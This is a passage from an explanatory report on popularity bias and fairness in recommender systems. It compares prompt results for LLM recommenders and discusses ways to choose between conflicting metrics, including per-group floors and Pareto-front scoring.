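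| | MRMC, plain prompt | MRMC, FairLRM | MRR, plain prompt | MRR, FairLRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, Qwen-max | 0.586 | 0.302 | 0.078 | 0.452 |
| Films, Llama | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.053 | 0.170 |
| Books, Qwen-max | 0.274 | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| Books, Llama | 0.198 | 0.168 | 0.341 | 0.330 |

These figures count users as popular-leaning if at least half of their choices are popular items. Alignment improved in all four cases and MRR in three. With a cut-off of 80% instead of half, MRR also rose in the fourth case, to 0.480.

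Alignment and MRR both improved by far the most for films with Qwen-max, where the plain prompt had the worst alignment and an MRR of only 0.078. A weak recommender is far from the point at which better alignment has to reduce accuracy, so better information about the user can improve both. A weak start doesn't guarantee a large gain, though, since MRR for books with Qwen-max started even lower and hardly rose. The film results show that the conflict is avoidable for Qwen-max, but a model that already predicts well may have less room to improve both.

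The film results also provide almost no evidence about niche users. With the cut-off at half, only nine of the 138,493 MovieLens users count as niche, so nearly all the prompts were for more popular films. The book data has 7,672 niche users out of 53,271, but the study doesn't report MRR separately for them.

The study's accuracy scores are also inconsistent with each other. For Qwen-max with the plain prompt on films, it reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.576 and an MRR of 0.078. On ten-item lists, MRR can never be less than a quarter of F1, because a list with many relevant items must have one fairly near the top. The MRR should therefore be at least 0.144. At least one of the two columns must measure something other than its stated definition, so the large rise in MRR needs confirmation.

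### Choosing between conflicting metrics

When the metrics really conflict, an operator can start by considering the harm at stake, then choose MRR for people looking for particular songs, exposure for job adverts, or popularity alignment for a group that keeps getting music it doesn't like.

A single change can reduce one harm and increase another. Schirmer and colleagues list some harms of popularity bias: worse service and more uniform content for users, lost income and visibility for artists, and lost customers and legal liability for platforms. System 2 raises the niche songs' share of group B's slots from 20% to 80%, which helps niche artists but makes it harder for group B's listeners to find a hit they are looking for. An operator could also decide, after seeing the results, that the most important harm is the one its system handles best. Naming the harm before the test would prevent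 this, but people could still disagree about which harm matters most.

Another response is to set a floor that every group must reach on every metric. Suppose each group needs an MRR of at least 0.08 and a URP within 3 points of zero. Of the four lists in the $\lambda$ table, only the one with two hits meets both requirements for group B. The rule is attractive because it doesn't reward levelling down, and a good score for one group can't make up for a bad score for another.

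But the result depends a lot on where the floor is. Raising the minimum MRR from 0.08 to 0.10 leaves no acceptable list. That may be useful, since the operator then knows to improve the model instead of reshuffling its lists. With eight niche candidates per listener, for example, System 2 would pass easily. The floor could also simply be unrealistic, and a service with many tiny groups could rarely show that all of them reach it. A floor for each group also can't limit the exposure gap, which is measured between two groups, so the operator would need a separate cap on the gap.

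The third response is to report the options without combining them. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option does better on one metric without doing worse on another, and the set of such options is the Pareto front. For group B's MRR and alignment, all four lists in the table are on the front. A list with no hits is not, because its URP of −2.4 points is as far from zero as the two-hit list's, but its MRR is 0.018 compared with 0.081.

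Along the front, each hit removed from group B's list brings URP 2.4 points closer to zero, but the first removal lowers MRR by 0.010, the second by 0.014 and the third by 0.021. Someone who cares about both metrics might therefore stop at two or three hits, an option that comparing only Systems 1 and 2 would not reveal.

A Pareto front can be hard to use when there are many systems, so Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, turn it into a score. Their method first builds the most relevant lists possible from the hidden test items. It then repeatedly replaces the most-recommended item with a rarely shown one, recording relevance and fairness along the way. A real system's score is its distance from a chosen point on this front, by default the midpoint. They measure fairness to individual items, so their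 results don't directly concern groups of users.

In tests of 16 combinations of recommenders and re-ranking methods on each of six datasets, the most relevant system was never the fairest. Averaging relevance and fairness picked a different best system from the distance score in 29% of cases, and in 74% of cases with artificial recommendations. Calculating the distance score from only six points on the Pareto front ranked the systems almost identically to using the full front.

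The disagreement with a plain average doesn't show which method is right. The disagreement also depends on how the distance is measured. The results above use straight-line distance, but Rampisela and colleagues show that if the distance is the sum of the shortfalls in relevance and fairness, the ranking is identical to the average's. The agreement between rankings from the two kinds of distance (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.23 to 1. On datasets where all the systems had similarly low relevance, fairness dominated the score, though less than it dominated the average. Rampisela and colleagues also rule out MRR as an input because it counts only one relevant item per user.

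A front built from the hidden test items can also misrepresent the conflict between MRR and alignment. In the music example, the front would be a single point with an MRR of 1 and no misalignment for either group, because lists built from the answers can satisfy both metrics. An operator whose recommender can't tell one niche song from another has to choose from the four lists in the table instead. Rampisela and colleagues found fronts close to perfect fairness and perfect relevance together on two of their datasets, so the trade-offs between the tested systems there came mostly from the systems' limits. A front built from lists that the operator's own model can produce is more useful for choosing a list, but it has to be rebuilt whenever the model improves.

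Even the right front doesn't show which groups do worse as we move along it. Every step from System 1 towards System 2 lowers group B's MRR without affecting group A, and an average over all listeners would hide this difference. Each point on the front therefore needs separate scores for each group.
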